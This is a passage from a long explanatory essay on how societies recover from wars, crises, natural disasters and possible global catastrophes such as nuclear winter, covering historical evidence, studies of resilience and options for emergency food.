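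This is hard to reconcile with the case of Vietnam, which was among the poorest countries in the world. One possible explanation is that Miguel and Roland compared districts within one country, where the government could move money between them. They found evidence that it directed extra investment to heavily bombed regions in the early 1980s. A whole country needs a richer neighbour or lender to provide such money, and Kugler and colleagues conclude that foreign aid helps the least developed countries only if it is massive and sustained.

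### Losses that last

Some shocks leave a permanent loss even in richer countries. Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, followed output in 190 countries after banking crises, currency crises, civil wars and other political upheavals. On average, output fell and then grew at about its old rate, so it never returned to its earlier path. The lasting losses ranged from about 4% to 16%, depending on the type of crisis. Output partly recovered only after civil wars. A banking crisis can have longer-lasting effects than an air raid, even though it destroys no buildings.

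The effects of natural disasters are more disputed. In *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, Eduardo Cavallo, Sebastian Galiani and colleagues (2013) compared each stricken country with a weighted blend of similar countries that had no disaster. Only the very largest disasters reduced output in the long run, and that result came entirely from Nicaragua and Iran, which had earthquakes in 1972 and 1978 respectively and revolutions in 1979. Once they took account of the revolutions, even the largest disasters had no significant effect on growth.

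By contrast, Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina (2014) found in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* that national income fell below its earlier trend after a cyclone and did not return to it within twenty years, in rich and poor countries alike. They reconstructed the winds of about 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008 to estimate each country's exposure. A storm among the worst tenth reduced income per person by 7.4% two decades later.

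The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The loss Hsiang and Jina find builds up over about fifteen years, as growth falls by roughly half a percentage point a year. A comparison of a few countries would easily miss so small a change, but data on thousands of storms can reveal it. They also measure income against its pre-storm trend, and a country's income can pass its old level while remaining below that trend.

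In most of these cases, the difference between lasting loss and quick recovery is whether institutions survived. The recoveries of Japan and West Germany fit this pattern, as do Nicaragua and Iran. Hirshleifer made the same distinction in his 1963 historical survey for RAND, the research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In a passage from the survey quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he attributes collapses that begin without visible destruction to threats to property and the breakdown of monetary exchange.

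Hirshleifer's main example is Russia after 1917. The civil war reduced industrial output to a fifth of its pre-war level, and between 1917 and 1920 Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half their people, many of whom left for the countryside to find food. The Bolsheviks won, but the economy then got worse because they tried to run it without markets or money and seized grain from farmers. When they allowed trade again in mid-1921, recovery began almost at once. Hirshleifer strongly favoured free markets, and the end of the fighting must have helped too. Still, the same land and factories produced much more after the rules changed, which physical damage can't easily explain.

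Cyclones do not fit so well, because their losses last even though they usually destroy property without bringing down governments. People may pay for repairs with money they would have spent on new schools and factories, or the next storm may arrive before they have finished. The model in the table includes neither effect, so it probably makes physical damage look more temporary than it is.

### Rebuilding after a nuclear war

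American planners in the Cold War used this history to predict what would follow a nuclear attack. Herman Kahn, RAND's best-known strategist, thought that most people exaggerated its effects. In *How Many Can Be Saved* (1959), he called nuclear war "a limited catastrophe" and argued that its limits might depend heavily on preparations made beforehand. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* included a table of how long the American economy would need to recover, headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States". The middle column here adds each death toll as a share of the US population at the time, roughly 180 million.

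| American dead | Share of population | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1% | 1 |
| 5 million | 3% | 2 |
| 10 million | 6% | 5 |
| 20 million | 11% | 10 |
| 40 million | 22% | 20 |
| 80 million | 44% | 50 |
| 160 million | 89% | 100 |

Kahn reasoned that the country consisted of two parts. The fifty or so largest urban areas, which he called the A country, would be the main targets. He thought the small towns and countryside, the B country, could survive without them and rebuild them in about ten years. The wars of the twentieth century provide some support for the upper rows of the table. The bottom rows are based only on judgement, because no industrial country has ever lost 44% of its people.

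Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, also saw no grounds in history for pessimism about eventual recovery, though he expected a period of privation. He was even more dismissive of the idea that survivors would turn into savages, which he said "can draw no support from the historical record" (quoted in Essential Scholars, 2023). Disaster sociologists mostly agree with him on this point, since neighbours usually help each other.

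But survivors need food and steel as well as goodwill. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, another RAND study, treated the problem as how to reach viability, a state in which survivors can support themselves permanently with what they produce. Until then they live on stocks, so they must restore production before the stocks run out.

A made-up example shows how close such a race could be. Suppose the survivors need 100 units of goods a month, including replacements for worn-out equipment, and have 300 units in store, while production starts at 40 units a month.

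| Situation | Monthly rise in production | Stocks needed to reach viability | Outcome with 300 in store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick repairs | 10 | 210 | Viable in month 7, with 90 left |
| Slow repairs | 5 | 390 | Stocks run out in month 7 |
| Slow repairs, rationing cuts need to 80 | 5 | 180 | Viable in month 9, with 120 left |

With slow repairs, the survivors are producing 70 units when the stores empty, and consumption has to fall by almost a third at once. Hungry people work less, and machines without spare parts break down, so production may start to fall just when it needs to rise. In the example, a modest cut in consumption at the start prevents this, which is one reason planners cared whether a government could still ration goods. Winter estimated the most that surviving resources could produce, and tentatively judged how heavy an attack would make viability unlikely without preparation,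 but he did not predict whether production would recover before the stores ran out.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was less confident than Kahn or Hirshleifer. In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), it expected that few essential goods apart from medicines would be desperately short at first. Restoring production would be much harder, because American industry depended on many intermediate steps, and survivors would have to find ways of producing goods without the destroyed plants. The office could not tell whether the surviving plants would be enough. It warned that a failure to reach viability in the Soviet Union could kill as many people as the attack. Even surviving machine tools might lie under rubble or in areas too radioactive to enter.

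In the same year, Arthur Katz raised a related doubt in *Economic and Social Consequences of Nuclear Attacks on the United States*, written for a congressional committee. He argued that totals of surviving factories and workers are misleading when a few industries concentrated in a few cities supply all the others, and when an attack also kills the doctors and managers on whom everyone else depends. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack*, a report from the same period, lists economic breakdown among the possible obstacles to recovery, along with epidemics, ecological damage and the late effects of radiation.

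An earlier article, *Social Effects of Nuclear War*, found no reasonable parallel between the recovery of Germany and the Soviet Union after 1945 and recovery from an attack of 1,000 to 2,000 megatons on American cities. This seems right about scale, since Hamburg lost half its buildings and under 3% of its people, while a large nuclear attack could destroy most of a whole country's buildings and kill most of its people within hours. The post-war recoveries are therefore weak evidence that a country would recover from such an attack, though the difference in scale does not show that it would fail to.

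### Help from an undamaged world

Nearly all the quick recoveries also had outside help. Around half a million people left Hamburg for good and settled elsewhere in Germany. Hiroshima's trains ran to towns that still had food, and Vietnam's bombed districts were in a country that also had less damaged ones. Hirshleifer writes that a crisis almost always draws support from beyond the damaged area. He therefore distinguishes disasters that strike a community, which the wider society can rescue, from those that strike a whole society.

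Gifts and subsidies were probably not decisive. Rebuilding grants did little for Japanese cities, and Kugler and colleagues judge that foreign aid was incidental for the most developed countries. Trade may have mattered more. Japan and West Germany could buy fuel, raw materials and machines abroad and sell their goods to countries whose customers still had money, but after a worldwide collapse there might be nobody to buy from.

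The Black Death comes closest to a shock that left no neighbouring area undamaged, and Jedwab and colleagues measured how much neighbours mattered. A city that lost 10% of its people was 8.7% smaller in 1400. If its whole region had lost 10%, the city was 11.5% smaller, and the region's total urban population fell by 14.7% because fewer new towns appeared. These estimates are imprecise, and they come from a time when most places fed themselves.

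Kahn's optimism also depended on help from an undamaged area, since he expected the B country to rebuild the A country. He wrote two decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which could ruin the B country's harvests too.

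## Why do some societies recover faster than others?

Outside help and surviving institutions explain many of the quick recoveries of the twentieth century, but they do not explain why neighbouring societies with similar resources have fared very differently in the same drought or epidemic. Researchers have proposed other factors, including past experience of disaster, political participation, strict social norms, inequality and ties between neighbours. Most tests of these factors compare societies that already differed in many ways, so they usually show correlations rather than causes.

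### Practice at recovering

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 154 population downturns in 16 regions over the past 30,000 years. Prehistoric people left no censuses, so the researchers estimated population changes from radiocarbon dates. Living things absorb a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die, so a laboratory can estimate the age of charcoal, seeds or bone. More people burn more wood and leave more rubbish, so a century with many dated remains probably had more inhabitants than one with few. Because each date is uncertain, the researchers spread it over its possible years, then added up all the dates from a region to get a curve of human activity. They also pooled dates close together at a single site, so that one intensive excavation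 would not look like a population boom.

They then fitted a curve of steady growth to each region and simulated 1,000 sets of dates from it. They recorded a downturn wherever the real curve fell below the range that covered 90% of the simulations. They measured how far activity fell, which they called resistance, and how much of the loss people had made up by the end of the downturn, which they called resilience. Suppose activity falls from 100 to 60 and stands at 90 when the downturn ends. The fall was 40 and the remaining gap is 10, so resilience is 2 × 40 / (40 + 10) − 1, or 0.6. The score is 1 for full recovery and 0 for none.

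The median downturn lasted 98 years. About 30% were over within 50 years, but 19% lasted more than 500. In about a third of cases, activity fell by more than half. In 86% of downturns, activity was still below its starting level at the end, often because another downturn soon followed. However, 40% ended with activity back to at least 90% of that level.

The frequency of downturns was the only factor that consistently predicted both scores. Populations with more frequent downturns lost less and recovered more of what they lost. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, so the spread of agriculture may have made people more vulnerable but given them more practice at recovering. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned more about their land, strengthened links with other communities and passed on habits that had worked, but radiocarbon dates can't show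 what people learned.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because of how the study defines frequency. It divides a downturn's place in the region's sequence by that downturn's length, so a region's third downturn scores 60 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years but 6 if it lasted 500. Short downturns therefore count as frequent almost automatically, and they also have less time to become deep. Some of the correlation probably comes from this arithmetic. The resilience score measures how complete a recovery was by the end of a downturn, not how quickly it happened, so "recovered faster" describes the result only loosely.

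Repeated stress can also wear a society down. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) uses yearly records of building activity and climate over eight centuries in what is now the south-western United States. Pueblo societies went through five great transformations in that time, and they had already become more fragile before most of these.

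Jehn's (2024) essay *How long until recovery after collapse?* raises the concern that modern civilisation might recover more slowly because it has had little experience of recovering from collapse. This is reasonable if practice matters, but the data don't show what kind of practice would help. Modern societies are well practised at repairing local damage with parts from elsewhere, as engineers do when they restore power after storms every year. But very few people have practised farming without fuel or living for years on rationed food, which they would need to do after a global shock.

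### Participation and strict norms

Disaster researchers usually argue that communities cope better when local people share in decisions. Some psychologists argue that "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and punish people who break them, cope better because a crisis requires everyone to act together. In *Social Resilience to Climate-Related Disasters in Ancient Societies* (2018), the anthropologist Peter Peregrine tested both ideas on 33 societies known from archaeology, before and after 22 climate-related disasters. He found more support for the idea that participation helps.

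Peregrine infers participation from what people left behind. Where a few people held power, rulers tend to appear on carved monuments and to have exotic goods in their homes and graves. Where leaders shared power, archaeologists have trouble identifying them and find more signs of communal feasts and rituals.

He later applied the same method to 20 societies that lived through the cold decades after AD 536, when three large volcanic eruptions cooled the northern hemisphere by 1 to 2°C. Some climate models predict similar cooling after a regional nuclear war with about 100 small warheads, so this is one of the few ancient shocks that resemble a modern global one. More participatory societies changed less. The correlation was about 0.47, which would mean that participation accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in how much societies changed.

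Peregrine measured participation before the disaster, so the disaster can't have caused it. But some other factor might have produced both participation and stability, and 20 cases are too few to rule out many alternatives. He also treats a society as resilient if its population, settlements and rituals changed little. A society that survived by reorganising itself does badly by that standard, though Cline would have ranked it near the top.

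Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, describe a similar pattern in Mexico. The hilltop city of Monte Albán dominated the Oaxaca Valley for more than a thousand years, and in its early phases it had many open plazas and temples but no obvious palaces. After about AD 800, elite houses grew larger and images of individual rulers became more prominent. The population then shrank while other settlements in the valley grew, some of them in even drier places, so drought alone is a poor explanation for the move. Among 26 Mesoamerican centres, those with more collective government tended to stay at their peak longer.

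Strict social norms may help societies cope with some shocks and hinder them in others. A mathematical model in *Cultural tightness and resilience against environmental shocks in nonindustrial societies* suggests that loose societies respond well to mild, slow shocks, while severe shocks require moderate strictness. Very strict societies may cope with regular severe shocks but struggle with new ones. Data from COVID-19 partly fit this model. *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity* (2026) links strict norms to better outcomes before vaccines arrived, but suggests that looser conditions may matter more for discovery and adaptation in the long run.

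Strict norms may also result from frequent disasters, since research described in Anthropology News found that food shortages, war and disease are all associated with stricter norms. The case for strict norms is weakest when a disaster is severe, fast and new, as a nuclear winter would be. Participation could help in any country, because it lets officials learn quickly what is happening locally and doesn't depend on foreign aid. Its measured effect is modest, though, and no form of government could stop crops from failing for lack of sunlight.

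### Inequality and the state

Peter Turchin and his colleagues explain crises with structural-demographic theory. As living standards fall for the majority, more wealthy or educated people compete for a fixed number of elite positions, and the state runs short of money and legitimacy. A drought that a cohesive society would have survived then sets off a revolt. The team tests these ideas with Seshat, a database of past societies compiled with historians and archaeologists.

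The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644, is their clearest example. In the eighteenth century the state stored grain and released it when harvests failed, and serious ecological shocks led to little unrest. By the nineteenth century the population had outgrown the farmland, corrupt officials had let the granaries decay, and many educated men had failed to win government posts. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, led the Taiping rebellion of 1850 to 1864, one of the bloodiest civil wars in history. Comparing the same state under similar natural shocks gives better evidence than comparing unrelated empires. But Britain and other foreign powers were also putting pressure on China by the nineteenth century, and the granaries may have mattered more than inequality.

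Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) collected data on 168 crises for *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* and found that the outcomes were largely unpredictable and uncorrelated with one another. In a preprint of the study, about half the crises involved a civil war, but only about 5% ended in some form of collapse. Worse crises did not bring more reform, which undermines the idea that societies rebuild better after greater disasters.

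Some of the same researchers nonetheless offer firm advice to governments. In *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026), they draw on four societies that avoided the worst outcomes, including Britain in the time of the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in the mid-nineteenth century, and the United States in the early twentieth. In both countries, some of the rich accepted reforms that reduced inequality, and the state gained the money and staff to carry them out. They contrast these cases with fourteenth-century Egypt, where the Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments during floods and plague, and civil war followed. They say the Mamluk empire collapsed soon afterwards, though the sultanate lasted until 1517.

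Four successes can't show how many other societies tried the same reforms and failed. Tests by other researchers have had mixed results. *The structural-demographic theory revisited* finds that American data from 1948 to 2020 do not support the theory's three main predictions for industrial societies. A comparison of the Roman, Han Chinese and Aztec empires, described in *April 2026 Updates* (2026), fits the idea that inequality causes instability, since the Aztec empire was the most unequal and the least stable, but it covers only three empires. Peregrine used archaeological data to test four explanations, including inequality, for why fighting increases after climate-related disasters. The data supported only one, that leaders who keep tight control of power may use violence to protect it.

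The case that inequality slows recovery, which is also part of Kemp's thesis, therefore rests on correlations and a few historical cases. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns how bad a crisis becomes rather than how quickly people rebuild afterwards. The Qing granaries are the example most likely to apply to a global shock, because a government that has stored food, and that people trust to share it fairly, can act without help from abroad.

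### Ties between neighbours

In *Building Resilience* (2012), the political scientist Daniel Aldrich compared how neighbourhoods and villages recovered from the Tokyo earthquake of 1923, the Kobe earthquake of 1995, the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 and Hurricane Katrina in 2005. He followed 39 neighbourhoods in Tokyo, using voter turnout and political gatherings as signs of how well residents could organise. These predicted population recovery better than earthquake damage, wealth or education did.

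Aldrich gives several reasons why social ties should speed recovery. Neighbours lend each other tools, money and shelter when shops and insurers are closed. They can also agree to return at the same time, since few families want to be the first back on an empty street. Organised communities are also better at getting officials to listen.

These ties can harm outsiders. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, villages with strong councils and good contacts won more relief after the tsunami, but the councils often left out women and people from the lowest castes. In New Orleans, neighbourhoods with high voter turnout were better at keeping out trailer parks for people who had lost their homes.

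Aldrich's evidence comes closer to showing cause than the comparisons of ancient societies do. He compared neighbourhoods within one city, which faced the same disaster under the same government, and matched those that were otherwise alike. But turnout is only a rough measure of friendship and trust, and it may partly reflect how settled or confident a district already was. If organised districts recover partly by winning relief that would have gone to other districts, the whole city benefits less than the differences between its districts suggest.

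Neighbours lending tools and returning together would still help after a global catastrophe, but contacts with officials would help much less if there was no relief to distribute. Studies in Bangladesh suggest that close family and neighbourhood ties help most with frequent, small disasters. For rare, large ones, links between different communities seem to matter more, and people have to build them before the disaster.

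### Do people panic, loot or share?

Sociologists have studied disasters systematically since the 1950s, many of them through the Disaster Research Center, which Enrico Quarantelli and his colleagues founded in 1963. Their research has found that people in danger seldom flee in blind panic. They usually look for relatives and help strangers, and neighbours do much of the early rescue work before professionals arrive. Looting after natural disasters is much rarer than news reports suggest. After Hurricane Katrina, reporters repeated false rumours of mass murder among the people sheltering in the New Orleans Superdome. The mayor meanwhile moved police from search and rescue to stopping looters, so exaggerated fears of disorder can lead to deaths.

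Disasters sometimes lead to widespread looting, as Hurricane Hugo did on the Caribbean island of St Croix in 1989. Quarantelli linked the looting to stark inequality and ineffective police as well as to the damage. New Yorkers stayed mostly calm in the blackout of 1965 but looted and burned shops in the blackout of 1977, when the city was close to bankruptcy and many people were out of work. The state of a society beforehand seems to affect how people behave in a disaster, though we can't tell from two blackouts which difference mattered.

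Some societies have rules for sharing. The psychologist Athena Aktipis studies one such system, which she and her colleagues call need-based transfers. Among Maasai herders in East Africa, partners in a relationship called *osotua* ("umbilical cord") may ask each other for livestock only when they are in need. A partner who is asked gives what is needed if he can do so without endangering his own herd, and neither keeps a tally of debts. In computer simulations by Aktipis and her colleagues, herds lasted longer under this rule than when owners kept accounts and expected repayment.

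Such sharing works because misfortunes usually strike partners at different times. Suppose each of two partners has a one in five chance of losing his herd in a given year. If the losses are independent, both lose their herds in only one year in 25, and in most years when one does, the other can help him. If a single drought causes all the losses, both lose their herds in one year in five and neither can help. A global catastrophe would be much more like the drought, although people in less damaged regions would still have something to give.

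Rodriguez is optimistic that survivors would not turn on one another. Her optimism is reasonable in the worst of her scenarios, in which nuclear and biological weapons kill 99.99% of people and leave about 800,000. Even if 99% of stored food and goods were also destroyed, there would be 100 times as much per person as before, so survivors would have little reason to fight over it. Cooperation would be harder in her nuclear winter scenario, because famine causes many of the deaths. Billions of hungry people could still be alive as the stores ran out, and they would have strong reasons to fight over what remained.

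### When help does not arrive

The disasters sociologists know best were short, and outside help came soon. The anthropologist Eric Jones, quoted in Planet Forward's *Climate extremes can ignite violence and more intolerant societies*, finds that people band together after a disaster for at least a short time. That finding doesn't cover what they do after several years.

*Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk* (Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues, 2026) examines the psychological effects of a lasting loss of infrastructure or sunlight. The preprint comes from ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes. It lists strains that would build up together, including hunger, uncertainty, lost sleep, interrupted medical treatment, failing institutions and the loss of any shared account of what is happening. Exhausted people make worse decisions and cooperate less,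 so essential work goes undone and conditions get worse for everyone. Stumpf-Biró and colleagues argue that a modest impairment in each person could therefore do disproportionate damage to society, which might pass through strain, fragmentation and collapse before it reorganised.

The preprint builds a framework from existing research and has no new data, so it shows how cooperation could fail but not how likely that is. Famines provide some evidence. In a 1980 review of responses to severe hunger, the anthropologist Robert Dirks described a common sequence. At first people become more generous and more active. As the shortage continues, they stop sharing with friends and distant relatives and look after their own households, and eventually even families may break up. This fits both the sociologists' findings and ALLFED's concern, because it starts with the cooperation seen after earthquakes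 and ends with behaviour much closer to that in the films. Dirks drew the sequence from many separate famines, not a controlled test, but hunger weakens people in the same way everywhere, so it probably applies to a global shock better than most of the evidence from ancient states does. If so, cooperation among survivors would depend heavily on how soon they could produce enough food.

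## How would survivors eat in the first years after a global catastrophe?

At first, survivors would eat the food already in silos, warehouses, shops and kitchens, which would last the whole world only a few months. Farmers harvest most grain once or twice a year, so traders, millers and governments need only enough to reach the next harvest, plus a margin in case it is bad. Storing more ties up money. In late 2025 FAO, the United Nations food agency, forecast record world cereal stocks of 925.5 million tonnes, and early in 2026 it expected the highest ratio of stocks to use since 2001. Even so, the forecast ratio reported by MercoPress (2026) is only 31.7%, or just under four months of normal use.

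David Denkenberger, an engineer who directs ALLFED, says in an interview collected by 80,000 Hours that estimating how long grain stores would last from normal use requires two corrections. People feed about half of the world's grain to animals, and they would get more food from it by eating it themselves. But about half of the calories in human diets come from other foods, and the world stores much less of those. He thinks the two corrections roughly cancel out.

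A much larger reserve is possible, but five years of dry food for seven billion people would cost many trillions of dollars. Denkenberger calculates that it would fill enough 150-litre drums to reach the Moon and back 40 times. Buying it quickly would raise food prices and leave millions more people malnourished.

### How long the stores would last

The grace period depends mostly on how many people are left to share the stores. A kilogram of grain contains about 3,500 kilocalories, so the world's 925.5 million tonnes of stored grain contain about 3.2 quadrillion. At the standard refugee ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day, one person needs 766,500 a year, so the stores could feed 4.2 billion people for one year. The table shows this grain divided among the survivors of a population of eight billion.

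| Share of people killed | Survivors | How long the grain lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 billion | 6 months |
| 50% | 4 billion | 13 months |
| 90% | 800 million | 5 years |
| 99% | 80 million | 53 years |

Most of the grain would rot long before 53 years were up, so the food in the bottom row would last only as long as people could keep it dry and free of pests. A war would also destroy some of it. Rodriguez assumes a global nuclear war would destroy 55% of supplies, because about that share of people live in nuclear-armed countries or their allies. With that loss, the grain in the 90% row would last a little over two years.

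Rodriguez estimates that leftover supplies would support billions of people for several months to a year, and hundreds of millions or fewer for perhaps a decade or more, though she calls this very rough. In her interview, she says supplies would last under a week if half the population died, but years if 99% died. The figure of under a week fits bottled water much better than food. Her notes assume that the world has 30 days' output of bottled water in store, at a million bottles a minute. That would last four billion people less than four days at three bottles each a day.

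Food is also less evenly distributed than averages suggest. Rodriguez says many countries have about six months of grain and many have almost none. She expects armed groups to seize supplies. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and critical systems did then fail everywhere, she thinks fighting and hunger would reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million.

A commenter on Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* strongly disagrees, arguing that half the population could harvest crops already in the ground, farm the better half of the land and eat the world's billion or so cattle. The commenter adds that farming is only about 5% of the world economy, and much of it produces luxuries such as meat, so there would be plenty of spare workers. Another commenter replied that people might refuse to work during a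 pandemic, and that soldiers could not replace them in critical industries.

The critic is probably right that Rodriguez's figure is too low for a pandemic. Sunlight and fields would be unaffected, so survivors would need the stores only until the next harvest. After a nuclear war, though, there might be no good harvest for several years.

### Nuclear winter and famine

A nuclear winter would happen only if soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where no rain can wash it out. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise higher, and winds would spread it around the world. The ground would start to cool within weeks and be coldest two to three years after the war, and the climate effects would last about a decade.

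The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from a 2022 study that combined climate, crop and fishery models. The table gives three of its scenarios. The last column shows how many people, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion, would have no food at the end of the second year if everyone else received a bare survival ration.

| Soot | War | Fall in crop calories | Killed directly | Without food |
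|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 warheads | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 larger warheads | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | US, Russia and allies, 4,400 warheads | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all three scenarios, famine would kill far more people than the bombs, mostly in countries that took no part in the war. The worst losses would be north of 30°N, an area that includes most of the United States, China and Europe. Australia would do much better because it already grows mostly wheat, which tolerates cooler weather.

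These figures assume that all international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. In the same models, if countries shared food equally, wasted none and fed no crops to livestock, everyone would have enough to eat even with 47 million tonnes of soot. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) describes other modelling in which continued trade and rapid, large-scale adaptation could prevent many and perhaps all of the famine deaths. Estimates for a large war therefore range from more than five billion famine deaths to potentially none, depending on what people do.

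Scientists also disagree about how much soot would rise. A group at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory expects much milder effects, and critics accuse the main group of climate modellers of making pessimistic assumptions. Those modellers reply that they cannot check the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are not easily available. According to Jehn, published views on how well modern cities would burn range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

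The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review ordered by Congress, found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in the human response. Old city fires may be a poor guide to modern ones, because builders now use different materials and follow stricter fire codes. Smoke that stays in the lower atmosphere washes out within days or weeks, so the outcome depends heavily on whether fires are intense enough to push it higher. Wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where it lingered for months, but it held at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table.

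The National Academies committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed too many weapons. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the table's worst case. But it did no modelling and did not link its scenarios to particular outcomes, so it gives no estimate of deaths. For a small regional war, it cites modelled losses of 3% to 16% across the main crops, not counting the effects of shortages of fuel, fertiliser, seed or labour. It recommends that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. Until that happens, the table is best read as an estimate of what would follow if the soot rose, and the chance that it would rise is unknown.

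### Food without normal farming

People have adapted to a sudden cold spell before, on a small scale. After the Tambora volcano erupted in 1815, New England farmers sold livestock they could not feed, and families ate fish they had thought unpalatable. Switching to resilient foods would be a similar adaptation on a much larger scale.

Moving crops is the simplest option. In a nuclear winter, most crops would be outside their normal climate range, so farmers could plant cold-tolerant ones, such as wheat and potatoes, closer to the equator. This needs little new equipment and could feed people after the first season. But farmers would need huge amounts of the right seed at short notice, as well as fertiliser and advice on plants they had never grown. Researchers have also not adjusted crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Scientists at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED are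 growing plants under such conditions in laboratory chambers, but Jehn writes that the trials are incomplete and will provide only a first data point.

Seaweed needs no land or fresh water, and the sea cools less than the land. The National Academies expect the cooling to stir the upper ocean and temporarily raise nutrients at the surface by about 30%, which would help seaweed grow. But in the worst cases, the light available for photosynthesis would fall by up to half. Growers would need ropes, boats, drying space and enough living seaweed to start with, so the pace of building farms would probably limit the harvest more than the seaweed's growth rate. Many seaweeds also contain too much iodine for people to eat in large amounts, so much of a big harvest would have to go to animals or fuel.

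People can't digest wood, but factories can turn it into sugar by removing the lignin, which makes wood stiff, and breaking down the remaining fibre. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, estimates that if engineers converted every American ethanol plant, brewery and paper mill, these could make enough sugar in a year to supply 52% of the country's calories. This would take about 40% of the wood that Americans already harvest each year. He thinks engineers could not convert every plant, so he counts on about three months' worth of food, with production starting six months after the disaster. Sugar provides energy but no protein, fat or vitamins. Mushrooms grown on wood are more nutritious, but need 15 to 25 times as much wood for the same calories.

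Some bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas. Companies already grow them in tanks and dry them into a protein-rich powder, mostly for animal feed. This method needs no sunlight or crops, so it would work even in the darkest nuclear winter as long as gas, electricity and factories were available. Current products do not provide complete nutrition, so people would also need other foods or supplements. Richards thinks producing these at the scale needed would be possible but challenging. Growing ordinary crops under lamps is much less practical, because feeding the United States that way would take almost seven times the electricity the country generates.

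### If all farming stopped at once

Richards's study, published in October 2025, examines the most extreme case, in which every crop in the United States dies instantly, nobody can plant another, and the country can't import food. People and machinery are unharmed. He asks whether Americans could replace farming with factories before their stored food ran out.

How long food stocks would last depends heavily on when the disaster strikes. Stocks are lowest in September, just before the maize and soya harvests, and would then feed the country for 21 to 22 months. In December they would last almost 70 months. Both figures assume a ration of 2,100 kilocalories a day, much less waste than now, and no crops used for animal feed or biofuel. Even September's stocks would last nearly two years because the country normally grows far more maize and soya than its people eat directly. The table shows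 how long each source would feed everyone if the disaster struck in September.

| Source | Days of food |
|---|---|
| Stored crops | 617 |
| Stored meat, dairy and eggs | 24 |
| Slaughtered livestock | 44 |
| Extra fishing, if the seas still have fish | 30 |
| Sugar from wood, if dead trees are usable | 91 |

Livestock add little because Richards assumes that workers could preserve only about 30% of the meat before it spoiled. With fish and sugar included, supplies would last about 26 months.

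To replace all the food after that, gas-fed bacteria would need about 16% of the United States' annual natural gas, 6% of its electricity and factories costing $530 billion (1.9% of GDP). American gas reserves could sustain this for more than 500 years. Richards concludes that the country could probably build the factories in time even in the worst case, but with little room for error.

A delay of a few months in starting factory food production could leave a country without enough food. Suppose a country has stored 22 months of food, and its factories start producing food after 12 months, with output rising steadily until it meets all needs in month 24. The factories supply half of what people eat during that second year, so the country needs only 18 months of food from its stores. If both dates slip by six months, it needs 24 months of food. The stores run out after about 23 months, when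 the factories are meeting only about 42% of needs. Richards therefore recommends drawing up engineering plans and building pilot plants before a catastrophe, as well as holding larger stocks.

He chose the United States because it is among the countries most likely to succeed, so the result is weak evidence about countries with small stores and few factories. He also assumes that industry is undamaged and people are unharmed, which rules out a nuclear attack on the United States. The study fits a crop disease or a distant nuclear war better, though even then he calls a total and instant loss of farming unrealistic.

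### If electricity and industry failed

Other catastrophes could shut down industry without blocking sunlight. A solar storm, a cyberattack, a nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere or a pandemic that kept workers at home could disable power grids. An early high-altitude nuclear test disrupted electricity in Hawaii, far from the explosion. Experts disagree about how much damage a modern grid would suffer, and Denkenberger thinks a solar storm would probably affect only part of the world.

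Lack of water would threaten survivors first, because a person can live for about three weeks without food but only about three days without water. Electric pumps would stop when the power failed, though gravity-fed supplies might continue for a long time. Fuel production and communications would usually fail too, so lorries would stop delivering food even where warehouses were full.

The effect on farming would come later and last longer. Modern farms depend on manufactured fertiliser, pesticides, tractors and irrigation pumps. Denkenberger estimates that output would fall by about half without them, while Jehn cites an estimate of up to 70%. People could eat much of the grain now fed to animals, so halving production would not necessarily starve half the world. But the remaining harvest would be far from many of the people who needed it, with few vehicles to move it.

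Between one and two billion people already live by small-scale farming, and many of them could continue with few industrial supplies. Rodriguez cites an estimate that traditional farming could support up to three billion people on a mostly vegetarian diet, well under half of today's population. Feeding that many people would take vast numbers of hand tools, ploughs and draught animals that rich countries no longer have.

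A worldwide backup network of shortwave radios could help survivors learn how to make water safe and where to find food. Sets that can reach across an ocean cost about $20,000 each, and Denkenberger estimates that the whole network would cost a few million dollars. These costs don't show whether spending on the network would do more good than spending on preventing the disaster.

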